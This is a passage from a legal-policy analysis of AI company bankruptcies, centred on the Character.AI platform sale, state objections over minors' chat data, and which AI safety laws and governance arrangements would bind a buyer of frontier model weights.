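These statements offered little protection to users. They described Character.AI's own practices and put no duty on the buyer, and they expired at the closing. Smirks and Pangs did not commit in the contract to any privacy or safety rules for the period after that. The contract also required a sale order that would:

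- approve the transfer of chats and account data without anyone's further consent
- protect the buyer from liability for users' interactions with Character.AI before the closing
- impose no obligations on the buyer that it had not accepted

The last requirement makes it harder for the judge to add the states' conditions. If Shannon ordered the buyer to keep the limit on minors' chats without its agreement, the order would not meet the terms of the contract and the buyer might be able to withdraw. Walsh had a similar worry when he refused to make 23andMe's buyer ask every customer for consent.

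Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old privacy policy unless users consented to changes, but the states said that the buyer would not have to comply with it. On the contract alone, the states are right. Saubestre's view depends on other law, and many states' consumer-protection laws could well support it if the buyer kept using data that people had provided under the old policy. Any argument for holding the buyer to the limit on minors' chats is weaker, because a company can usually change how its product works without anyone's permission.

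### Who was behind the buyer

On November 19 Character.AI asked the court to let it keep the name of the buyer's financial backer confidential. It argued that the name was "commercially sensitive" and that disclosing it could reveal the backer's investment strategy and weaken the backer's ability to compete in AI (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

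A company less than a week old has no record of keeping promises, so its backer's identity is some of the best evidence of what it will do. In the 23andMe case, some states dropped their opposition partly because they knew who would own and run the business. A secret backer would be much more worrying in a sale of dangerous weights, because it could be a foreign government or someone who intended to post the weights online.

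Later in November, the company disclosed that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Giella, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the U.S. Trustee and the ombudsman then withdrew their objections to Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, and that the judge approved it. Octave Fund I, which the firm manages, owns all of Smirks and Pangs, according to Faisal's *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (2026).

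This concession shows that officials can get information about a buyer quickly if they object before a judge approves the buyer. But knowing who owned Smirks and Pangs did not oblige the company to meet the states' conditions, and it became the lead bidder under a contract that still contained none of them.

### The objection by 42 attorneys general

The coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia by November 20, when it objected to the platform sale. The buyer would have received the chats of more than 21 million U.S. accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The buyer would also have received internal risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it had flagged.

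One of the states' two legal arguments was that state law barred the company from selling users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats that people had written as minors. Walsh accepted a similar argument in principle in the 23andMe case, but found that the states' laws did not cover that deal. Character.AI is selling its platform directly, whereas 23andMe used a new subsidiary, so the states' laws may cover this sale.

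They also argued that nobody could transfer the platform without the safeguards that state consumer-protection and companion-chatbot laws require. Under this argument, some of the safeguards are legal duties for whoever runs the product. If the judge agreed, it would not matter that Character.AI had called its limit voluntary, as long as a statute required something similar.

The states asked the judge to reject Smirks and Pangs as the lead bidder, to deny its breakup fee and, at a minimum, to keep children's conversations and other sensitive data out of any sale. They also asked him to exclude the models trained on that data, and cited the FTC's model deletion orders in support.

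Excluding the models could have ended the sale. As Jones pointed out, Character.AI says in its training disclosure that it trains its models on users' interactions. If most of the models had been trained on some sensitive chats, the buyer would have received an app with few or no models to run it. The states' filings suggest that the judge could find out which models were affected, because Character.AI had told the buyer that it kept records of where each model's transferred training data came from and which consents applied.

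### What changed with the winning bid

The company held its auction and announced the results on December 2 in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the platform with a bid of more than $32 million, with $24.7 million of it in cash and the rest in other consideration. Disney won its license for $20 million. Immersive Holdings, the backup bidder, can buy the platform if the first deal fails.

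The sale includes the brand, the website, the mobile apps and the AI models. It also includes 58 contracts for servers and other AI infrastructure, according to The News International. The buyer would therefore get nearly everything it needs to keep running the same product.

The auction raised the cash price by $14.7 million, or 147 percent. The increase helps creditors, but it does not measure how much safety terms are worth to a bidder. In its announcement, the company did not disclose how much Immersive had offered or whether any bidder had offered to accept the states' conditions. The public therefore never saw a choice like the one between Larkfield's two bids.

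The company also announced that it would not transfer the accounts or associated data of users under 18 to Smirks and Pangs. It did not explain the change, but the 42 attorneys general had asked for something similar less than two weeks earlier, and their pressure is the most likely reason. If so, the exclusion is good evidence for the conditional-sale view, because the states got it without first proving in court that the law required it.

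An exclusion is also easier to enforce than a promise about future conduct, because Character.AI can carry it out at the closing by keeping the data. The company did not announce whether it would then delete the data, as RadioShack had to do with the customer files it could not sell. Until someone deletes it, a company with no business and few staff would still hold some very sensitive conversations between children and chatbots.

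The exclusion may also miss many of the chats that worried the states. The states believed Character.AI had wrongly classified much of its data from minors as adult data, because it lacked adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025. A 14-year-old who entered a false birthdate would still appear as an adult. Someone who wrote to a chatbot at 16 and has since turned 18 might no longer count as an under-18 user, depending on how the contract defines the term.

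Excluding children's accounts from the sale does even less about the models. If Character.AI trained them on children's chats, the buyer benefits from those chats even without the accounts. The exclusion also does not stop children from opening new accounts after the sale, when only the buyer would decide what they could do.

The measures that the states and the company had discussed have fared very differently:

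| Measure or asset | Under Character.AI | Under the November contract and the December announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on minors' open-ended chats | Voluntary since 2025 | No specific commitment by the buyer |
| Age checks | In place, but the states thought them inadequate | Character.AI's statements about them expire at the closing |
| Help for users in crisis and monitoring of chats | Company policy | No specific commitment by the buyer |
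| Privacy policy | In force, with a clause on business transfers | No duty in the November contract to keep it |
| Accounts of users under 18 | Part of the deal in November | Excluded, according to the company |
| AI models | Trained on users' interactions | Included in the sale |

### The buyer's commitment

Character.AI denied that it was selling data to a data buyer and said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. This is a fair answer to some of the criticism, because a buyer that runs the same service is closer to the FTC's idea of a qualified buyer than a company that wants only the chats, and many users would presumably be upset to lose their chats.

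The company also wrote that Smirks and Pangs was "committed to maintaining the high safety and privacy standards that Character.ai has upheld." But the November contract imposed no such duty, and the company cited no new term that did. The judge has not yet entered a sale order that could make the commitment enforceable. The company did describe the exclusion of minors' accounts as one of the "terms of the transaction."

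Even in a contract, the wording would be about as hard to enforce as the duty to customers that Walsh declined to impose on 23andMe's buyer. It omits the limit on minors' chats and does not specify how long the buyer will maintain the standards. It also holds the buyer to what Character.AI "has upheld," although dozens of states doubt that the company upheld adequate standards.

A state might still call the statement deceptive if Smirks and Pangs repeated it to keep users on the platform and then removed the safeguards without warning. For now, a company formed in November has replaced Character.AI's specific voluntary policy, which Character.AI could have changed at any time, with a vaguer voluntary statement.

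### What the judge has still to decide

The sale needs Shannon's approval at a hearing set for December 7 and 8, 2026. If he approves it, the company expects to complete the sale around December 31.

At $8 million to $9 million a month, Character.AI would lose roughly $21 million to $24 million between its filing and the end of December, nearly as much as the cash it expects from Smirks and Pangs. Each further month would use up about a third of that cash. These figures assume the company has not reduced its monthly losses since it filed, but even losses at half that rate would give creditors a strong reason to oppose a long fight over safety terms.

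The procedures also limit new objections. After the auction, parties can challenge how the company ran the auction or any changes to the stalking-horse contract, but they cannot raise a new objection to a winner that was already a stalking horse. People who first heard of that buyer in December, such as parents who read about it in the news, therefore cannot object to it. The states filed their objection to the platform sale on November 20, two days after the published deadline, so the company could argue that it was late unless the states had obtained an extension.

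Shannon has some room to bargain because Immersive is the backup bidder, so the platform would not necessarily shut down if Smirks and Pangs refused a modest condition and withdrew. He could also encourage the states and the buyer to reach an agreement, as the states and RadioShack's buyer did in the case he handled in 2015. An agreement that specified the limit on minors' chats, set how long it would last and let the attorneys general enforce it would be the conditional-sale view's first clear success on an AI safety measure.

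He could instead approve the sale with only the usual clause preserving regulators' powers over the new owner. The states could then enforce the safeguards their laws require, but Smirks and Pangs could drop the rest.

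## Which AI laws would bind a buyer

How much Smirks and Pangs could drop depends on whom each law covers. Laws on companion chatbots generally cover whoever runs the chatbot, so a new owner must obey them from its first day. But the main state laws on catastrophic risk cover companies that have trained an advanced model. A buyer could therefore acquire a model that can help someone make a biological weapon and have fewer legal duties to the public than the bankrupt company did.

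Suppose Larkfield used 3 × 10²⁶ computing operations to train its main model, and the winning bidder is Newco, a company an investment fund formed last month. Newco has no revenue and has never trained a model. It plans to run Larkfield's model unchanged.

### California's SB 53

The closest real equivalent to Larkfield's statutory duty is in the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), which the governor approved that September. It requires a "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon, acting criminally without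 meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model," which is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

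Newco fails the training test, and the act has no clause for a company that only acquires a model. Newco therefore does not have to adopt Larkfield's framework or write its own. It also does not have the duties that apply to frontier developers of any size, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If Newco hired Larkfield's safety staff, they would lose the act's special protection for employees who report a catastrophic danger, although California's general whistleblower law would still cover them.

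The revenue test would matter if Newco later trained a frontier model of its own. Affiliates' revenue counts, so Newco would meet the test even as a new company if the fund behind it controlled companies that earned more than $500 million. Without such affiliates, Newco would have at least a year's grace. If it bought the business in January 2027, earned $600 million that year and started training in June, it would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. Until then it would have to report incidents but would not face the act's civil penalties, which apply only to large developers.

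The same test could free Larkfield while it is still in bankruptcy. Suppose its revenue fell from $600 million in 2025 to $450 million in 2026 as customers left. On January 1, 2027, it would stop being a large frontier developer and would no longer be legally required to follow its framework. Section 959(b) would not preserve that requirement, because it only makes Larkfield obey whatever state law still applies.

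Newco's position is less certain if it fine-tunes the model. The definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use," which suggests Newco would have to use more than 10²⁶ operations itself. But the act also counts the original training run together with later modifications, so California could argue that even light fine-tuning makes Newco the trainer of a model already over the threshold. Newco probably has the better reading, since it did not use Larkfield's computing power, but no court has decided the question.

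Whether a buyer is bound also depends on the form of the deal. If Larkfield reorganizes under new owners, it is still the company that trained the model, and its new owners' revenue counts toward the $500 million. If it follows 23andMe's example by moving the weights into a new subsidiary and selling that, the buyer gets a company that has not trained a model.

California may have some leverage before the sale closes. The act defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software." Selling an unreleased model to Newco arguably fits that definition. If so, Larkfield would have to publish a transparency report by the time of the transfer and, if it were still a large developer, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Other bidders, the states and the judge could then read these disclosures. Larkfield's lawyers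 would point to an exception for access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, which would fit a sale to a buyer that planned more training.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the act's definitions, including "frontier developer," which gives legislators a regular opportunity to close the gap for buyers.

### The clause New York removed

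New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally covered buyers. Under an early version published by the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred "full intellectual property rights" in a frontier model and kept none for itself, the recipient became the "large developer," with all of the act's responsibilities. Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act* shows that the clause was still in the bill that went to the governor. The clause appeared in the exemption for universities, but it applied to a transfer by any "person." It would have covered Newco, although a seller could have avoided it by keeping some minor right in the model.

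Amendments to the act removed the clause. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), replaces the whole original article and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's definitions almost word for word, so Newco again falls outside it.

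The amended act still mentions transfers in one place, its disclosure rule. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. It must renew the statement every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it. Such a rule would be useful in a bankruptcy sale, since Character.AI at first tried to keep its buyer's backer secret.

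It is unclear whether Newco would have to file. A seller that has transferred its only model has nothing left to operate, so the renewal rule seems meant to make the new owner file. The act also lets the office fine "any person" who operates a large frontier model without the required disclosure. Newco would argue that the section requires disclosure only from large frontier developers, and that the renewal rule still has a purpose when one large developer sells to another. Newco's reading is the more natural one. Even if it lost, the fine would be $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any share of the office's costs that it owed, which is very little compared with the $500 million it had just paid for the model.

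The new office can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting requirements. It could clarify who must file after a transfer, but a court might strike down a rule that extended the act to companies outside its definitions.

### When a buyer becomes a provider in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose models on the "provider." Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Larkfield's model took 30 times that many. The provider of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. Unlike the American statutes, the Act has no revenue threshold that would exclude Newco.

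A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Placing it on the market means making it available there for the first time. If Larkfield already sold its model in the EU, Newco neither developed the model nor was the first to offer it there. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), give four examples of who counts as a provider, and none is a company that buys a finished model. Under the Act, a company can become the provider of a high-risk AI system by putting its own name on someone else's system, but there is no equivalent rule for general-purpose models.

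The Commission could still argue that Newco replaces Larkfield as the provider. Its guidelines treat a model as the same model throughout its life, and the provider of a model with systemic risk must keep assessing it for that long. If Larkfield liquidates and Newco is not the provider, no one would have to assess the model while Newco keeps selling it to Europeans. The argument fits the Act's purpose better than its wording. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

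Newco would have a much weaker defense if Larkfield had never offered the model in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and another company builds the model into a product that it sells there, the second company becomes the model's provider. By the same logic, Newco would probably be the provider of any Larkfield model that it was the first to bring to the EU.

Modifying the model can also make Newco a provider, but only if the change is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. For Larkfield's model, a third is more than 10²⁶ operations. If Newco could neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold would drop to a third of 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times lower. Newco could remove the model's safety training with far less computing power than either amount, so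 that change would not meet the threshold. The Commission might still treat it as an exception, because the guidelines base the threshold on an expected change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

Larkfield's signature of the EU's Code of Practice almost certainly would not bind Newco, because signing is a provider's voluntary choice about how to show that it complies with the Act. If Newco became a provider, it could sign the code itself or persuade the Commission that its own methods were adequate. The code would not apply to Newco if it did not become a provider.

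The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026, but providers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that amendments to the Act took effect on July 27, 2026. They mainly delayed the rules on high-risk systems, and DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models remain in place.

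### Companion chatbots

Newco would get no such relief from the laws on companion chatbots, because they apply to the company providing the service. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires operators to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Mitrani's *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. California's SB 243, in effect since January 1, 2026, is fairly similar but has some differences in its protections for minors, according to Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws RAISE the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*.

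New York has gone much further for minors. Fox Rothschild reported that a bill against unsafe companion features had passed both houses, and the New York State Senate's *General Business Law* now lists it as Article 48. The bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. If Smirks and Pangs closes its purchase of Character.AI's platform on schedule, it would own the platform for about a day before the new rules apply.

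Article 48 prohibits operators from giving minors a chatbot that, among other things, claims to be human or alive, implies a personal or professional relationship with the user, flatters the user, encourages secrecy, or uses personal matters that the user shared more than 12 hours earlier. These rules prohibit most of what makes a character a companion, so the law's effect is close to that of Character.AI's voluntary limit on minors' open-ended chats.

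The operator must also check users' ages before offering these features. It can take a user's word only when the user claims to be a minor, so a 14-year-old could not pass the check by typing an adult's birthdate. Whatever the sale contract requires, New York's two laws at least partly cover four of the states' nine conditions for Character.AI's buyer: those on age checks, minors' chats, crisis safeguards and characters posing as professionals. The laws do not replace the conditions on privacy and training data.

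The remedies are serious enough to affect a bid. The state can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, so about 1,300 violations could cost Smirks and Pangs as much as its $32 million bid. A court can order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it, whereas the FTC obtained its model deletion orders through settlements. The definition of "operator" mentions affiliates and beneficial owners, which could include the fund that owns Smirks and Pangs. The court must hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they chose their structure to unreasonably avoid liability and this would frustrate recovery.

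Article 48 would also apply to Newco. It covers any generative AI system that holds an ongoing, adaptive conversation, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service. If Newco offered Larkfield's general chatbot to New Yorkers, it would have to check their ages and keep the model from flattering children. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would require Newco to test whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent.

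Article 48 does not cover conversations with users who are physically outside New York, so a buyer could drop Character.AI's limit for teenagers in states with weaker laws. A second New York law, the Safe by Design Act, takes effect the same day as Article 48. According to Ungovr, it requires AI companion features to be off by default on platforms that minors are likely to use. A national platform might find it easier to apply New York's rules everywhere, but neither law requires it to.

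### Limits on who may buy

Export controls and foreign-investment review depend on where the weights are going and who will own them, so Newco's lack of training experience makes no difference. The Commerce Department's export rules restrict sending certain technology abroad, and sharing it with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export. If the rules cover Larkfield's weights, Larkfield may need a license to sell them to a foreign company, and Newco may need one if it later does the same. The rules generally do not cover published technology, which is a serious weakness for files that anyone can copy.

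The Commerce Department has shown that it will use these powers against an American developer as well as a foreign buyer. On June 12, 2026, it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the resulting arrangement as licensing in practice. If the department can do this to the company that trained a model, it can probably do it to one that bought the model. But the department intervenes case by case, so under these powers Newco would not have to test anything or maintain any safeguard until the department acted.

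The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, reviews deals that could give a foreign person control of an American business, including deals that arise from a bankruptcy. It can negotiate conditions with the buyer, and the president can block a deal on national-security grounds. The first stage of a full review can last 45 days, longer than General Motors' entire sale process, so creditors would see a foreign bidder for Larkfield as slower and riskier even if it offered more.

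A foreign buyer could therefore face stricter terms than Newco, because the committee can demand security measures and penalize a buyer that breaks its agreement. Newco would face no review if its fund and investors were American, even if its plans were careless. A foreign company that bought only a copy of the weights might also avoid review, since buying a single asset does not always count as taking control of a business. Export controls would then be the main federal limit on the sale.

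### What Congress might change

Federal action could remove some state duties before a buyer faces them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 11, 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard." An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, so Larkfield and its buyer would have to keep obeying these laws unless a court or Congress set them aside.

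In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would pause some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law.

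That wording would probably suspend much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Chatbot laws would be more likely to survive, because they regulate a service rather than a model's development. Suspending state duties that did not apply to Newco anyway would change little for it. For a sale, it matters more whether the federal definition of a large developer would include a company that acquires a model.

A Senate draft could cover buyers more fully. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that negotiators wanted AI companies to owe a duty of care and the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. That power could apply to Newco as well as Larkfield if Congress wrote it to cover whoever releases the model. But the draft would also override state AI laws, and if that included the chatbot laws, Newco could lose the duties that most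 clearly apply to it now. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026.

### Newco's duties after the sale

| Duty | Does it bind Newco? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York and California rules on companion chatbots | Yes, if it offers such a chatbot there | They cover whoever operates the service |
| New York's ban on unsafe features for minors, from January 1, 2027 | Yes, if it offers a covered chatbot there | It has no training or revenue test |
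| Export controls | Yes, if the rules cover the weights | They restrict the transfer, whoever makes it |
| Foreign-investment review | Only if the deal could give a foreign person control of a U.S. business, or meets another test for review | It depends on the buyer's ownership and what it buys |
| Publishing and following a safety framework under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | No | Newco has not trained a frontier model |
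| Reporting critical safety incidents under SB 53 or the RAISE Act | No | Newco has not trained a frontier model |
| Larkfield's signature of the EU Code of Practice | Almost certainly not | It is one provider's voluntary choice |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act duties after light fine-tuning | Unclear, probably not | The acts may or may not count Larkfield's computing power |
| New York's ownership disclosure after a transfer | Unclear, probably not | The renewal rule mentions transfers, but the duty is on large frontier developers |
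| EU provider duties for a model already sold in Europe | Unclear | The definition does not mention buyers, but the duties last for the model's whole life |
| EU provider duties for a model new to Europe | Probably | Newco would be the first to offer it there |
| A federal duty of care or power to block a release | Unclear | Congress has not passed the Senate draft |

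## Which arrangements made before insolvency survive it

SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably do not cover a buyer like Newco, so Larkfield's founders might try to make the company's safety promises outlast it. They would have to act while the company was still financially healthy. The Bankruptcy Code blocks most arrangements that take something away from a company because it has failed. It is more likely to allow arrangements that limited what the company owned all along, but these make it harder for the company to borrow.

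### Clauses triggered by insolvency

The simplest plan is a contract that transfers Larkfield's weights to a safety foundation on the day Larkfield becomes insolvent. Such a term is called an ipso facto clause, and the U.S. Bankruptcy Code makes most such clauses unenforceable. Section 541(c)(1) (*Title 11—Bankruptcy*, 2020) brings the debtor's property into the estate despite any clause that would forfeit it because of insolvency or a bankruptcy filing. Section 363(l) lets the debtor sell the property despite such a clause. Under section 365(e), once the case begins, the other party to an executory contract cannot end or change it solely because of a term tied to the debtor's insolvency, financial condition or bankruptcy.

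The foundation would therefore get nothing, and the weights would go to auction. Congress had good reason to make ipso facto clauses unenforceable in bankruptcy, because otherwise every large supplier would demand one and little would be left for creditors without one.

However, Holland & Knight (2006) points out that some terms only look like ipso facto clauses, and that not every insolvent company files for bankruptcy. Section 365(e) applies only after the bankruptcy case begins, so a contract that ended earlier stays ended. It also covers only triggers related to money or bankruptcy. It therefore seems not to cover a license that ends if Larkfield releases an untested model, though it does cover one that ends when Larkfield's cash drops below $50 million.

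Even with a valid trigger, the foundation would be wise to act before Larkfield files for bankruptcy. After the filing, it would have to ask the judge to lift the automatic stay before it could terminate the contract. The Fifth Circuit concluded, in an opinion published by Justia, that the stay applies even to a termination that an exception to section 365(e) might allow.

A restriction that applies at all times is more likely to survive insolvency than one that takes effect at insolvency, because section 363(l) overrides only the latter and the estate generally gets no greater rights than the debtor had. But Larkfield can lift a self-imposed restriction at any time, so someone else must hold the right to enforce it. The buyer will then ask the court to remove that right under section 363(f).

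### Giving the weights away or deleting them

Larkfield's managers might instead give the weights to the foundation a few weeks before filing. Section 548 of the U.S. Bankruptcy Code allows a trustee to undo such a gift as a fraudulent transfer if it was made within two years before the filing, even if nobody committed fraud in the ordinary sense. The trustee can do this by showing either that the company intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors, or that it received less than reasonably equivalent value and was in financial trouble, for example because it was already insolvent or because the transfer made it so. The trustee can also use state laws, which often cover transfers made up to four years earlier.

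An exception protects some gifts to charity, but it covers only cash and financial instruments given by natural persons. A gift of model weights by Larkfield would meet neither condition.

A company that looks healthy can still fail this test. Suppose Larkfield's business is worth $1 billion, including $800 million for the weights, and it owes $720 million, so its assets exceed its debts by $280 million. If it gives the weights away, it has $200 million left and is $520 million short. Because the gift made Larkfield insolvent, a trustee could reverse it if the company filed for bankruptcy within two years, even if the donors were sincere.

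The foundation would be much safer if it paid a fair price, though few safety foundations could afford $800 million. Section 548 protects a good-faith recipient to the extent of the value it gave, and Larkfield's creditors would have the cash to claim instead of the weights.

Deleting the weights is harder to undo, because a trustee normally recovers a fraudulent transfer from whoever received it, and nobody receives deleted weights. The creditors would probably sue the managers instead. The lender would have an especially strong complaint, since the managers would have destroyed the main collateral for its $300 million loan. Managers who waited until after the filing would need the court's permission, which creditors would oppose. Deletion is the most reliable way to keep the weights from a careless buyer, provided the managers find every copy, but it is probably also the riskiest for the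 people who order it. Their legal position would be much stronger if a regulator had already ordered the deletion.

### Board seats and special shares

Some leading developers have tried to protect their missions through corporate governance. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, like Larkfield, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) identifies it as a Delaware company. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees, whose backgrounds include AI safety and national security. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust holds Class T stock, a special class that lets it elect and remove some directors. Anthropic says directors appointed by the Trust became a majority of the board when Vas Narasimhan joined.

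The Trust's power is limited even while the company is solvent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's October 2026 filing as leaving the founders largely in charge through a special Class F share. The founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which takes over only once enough founders leave. Mowshowitz also thinks the Trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

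In OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation received about 26 percent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

Either structure could help in the first weeks of a Chapter 11 case, because the directors normally stay in office and would choose when to sell, which bidders to approach and what terms to ask for. Directors appointed by a safety-minded trust might look harder for a careful buyer, though they would still owe duties to the estate.

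After that, the structure offers very little protection. If the company sells its weights, the holder of the special shares can still elect its directors, but the company no longer has the model. If the company reorganizes under a plan that cancels the old shares and gives new ones to creditors, the special shares are cancelled too. In Chapter 7, a bankruptcy trustee takes over from the directors.

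Shareholders have a right to be heard in a Chapter 11 case, so Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could probably object to a sale. But shareholders are paid last, and a judge has little reason to defer to them when creditors will not be paid in full. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, which protects their independence in ordinary times but leaves them in bankruptcy with no debt to bid in a sale and no claim to vote on a reorganization plan.

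The OpenAI Foundation could in principle buy the weights or pay a buyer to accept safety terms. However, much of its wealth is in OpenAI shares, which would be nearly worthless when it needed the money. OpenAI also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware when it restructured, and they can enforce them. But a buyer would argue that it isn't bound by commitments it didn't make.

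The weakness matters even if neither company is near insolvency. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, and he estimates that it had made roughly $800 billion in compute commitments. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases in the filing. If a company like this failed, its suppliers could have enormous claims, all ranking ahead of its stock. Because lenders' claims also rank ahead of stock, governance commitments cost lenders almost nothing, which helps explain why developers can adopt them so easily.

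### Shares that can veto a filing

Larkfield could go further and issue a share whose holder must consent before the company files for bankruptcy. Lenders have tried this, often by taking a token stake known as a golden share. Courts have treated these shares differently depending on whether the holder was really an investor.

Intervention Energy, an oil and gas company, owed about $140 million to an investment fund, EIG. In 2015, the company broke the terms of its loan. EIG agreed to waive the defaults if the company raised $30 million, but it also demanded one ownership unit and a rule that every unit holder must approve a bankruptcy filing. EIG paid $1 for its unit, and another investor held the other 22 million units.

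The company filed for bankruptcy in May 2016 without EIG's consent, and EIG asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Carey of the Delaware bankruptcy court refused (*In re Intervention Energy Holdings, LLC*, 2016). He held that the consent requirement was "tantamount to an absolute waiver" of the right to seek bankruptcy relief and therefore void under federal public policy. He stressed that EIG was mainly a creditor, held a tiny stake and owed no duty to anyone but itself.

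The Fifth Circuit enforced a veto two years later. Franchise Services of North America, a car rental company, had sold all of its preferred stock, convertible into 49.76 percent of the company, to a subsidiary of the investment bank Macquarie for $15 million. The company's charter required a majority of each class of shareholders to approve a bankruptcy, so the subsidiary could block one. The company also owed Macquarie itself $3 million in fees. It filed in 2017 without holding a vote because it feared the shareholders would refuse.

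*Franchise Svc of North America v. United States Trustee, et al* (King, 2018) upheld the dismissal of a bankruptcy case. The court reasoned that state law determines who can file for a corporation, and that federal law does not take away a genuine shareholder's vote on filing just because the corporation also owes the shareholder money. The court found it hard to believe that anyone would invest $15 million just to protect a $3 million bill. It did not decide whether the vote would stand if the holder had no stake in the company, or if the stake was only a ruse to secure a debt. It also assumed, without deciding, that Delaware law lets a charter grant such a vote.

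In *A Golden Share and the Conflict*, Goffman and Okike (2017) read the earlier cases as suggesting that a veto is enforceable only if its holder must consider the company's best interests. The Fifth Circuit later rejected that requirement for genuine shareholders, but its decision does not bind a Delaware bankruptcy court, and Carey did mention that EIG owed no duty.

A safety trustee, an independent body that holds rights on the public's behalf, fits neither case well. If it has lent Larkfield nothing, it is not a creditor trying to escape bankruptcy, but if it paid $1 for its share, it is barely an investor either. Its veto would be easier to defend if it had a duty to consider Larkfield's interests, although that duty might sometimes require it to consent. The veto would be harder to defend if the trustee also held a lien, because the trustee would then be much more like EIG.

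Larkfield's suppliers could also get around the veto by forcing the company into bankruptcy. *Bankruptcy and Insolvency Issues* (2022) notes that three unsecured creditors with modest undisputed claims are usually enough to start an involuntary bankruptcy. The lender might welcome a veto, since a filing would stop it from seizing the weights. The veto would mostly hurt suppliers, who would have a harder time getting a court to share out the proceeds. It also wouldn't make the eventual owner keep Larkfield's pledge.

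### A safety trustee with a lien

A lien gives a safety trustee a much stronger position in bankruptcy than a share does, but it has to secure a debt. To create one, Larkfield could promise to pay a foundation $60 million if it ever sold the weights to a buyer that rejected its safety commitments. Like the evaluator's fixed payment for breach, that promise might be an unenforceable penalty. Section 548 also covers obligations as well as transfers, so a bankruptcy trustee could try to have the promise set aside if Larkfield got nothing in return.

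A real loan is safer. Suppose the foundation lends Larkfield $60 million and takes a lien that ranks behind the existing lender's. It agrees to forgive the loan if the buyer accepts the commitments. The two bids would then be worth the same to everyone else:

| Who is paid | $500 million bid without conditions | $440 million bid with safety conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | $300 million | $300 million |
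| Foundation | $60 million | $0 |
| Workers and tax authorities | $20 million | $20 million |
| Suppliers | $120 million | $120 million |
| Suppliers' recovery per dollar owed | 30 cents | 30 cents |

*The figures leave out interest and the costs of the case.*

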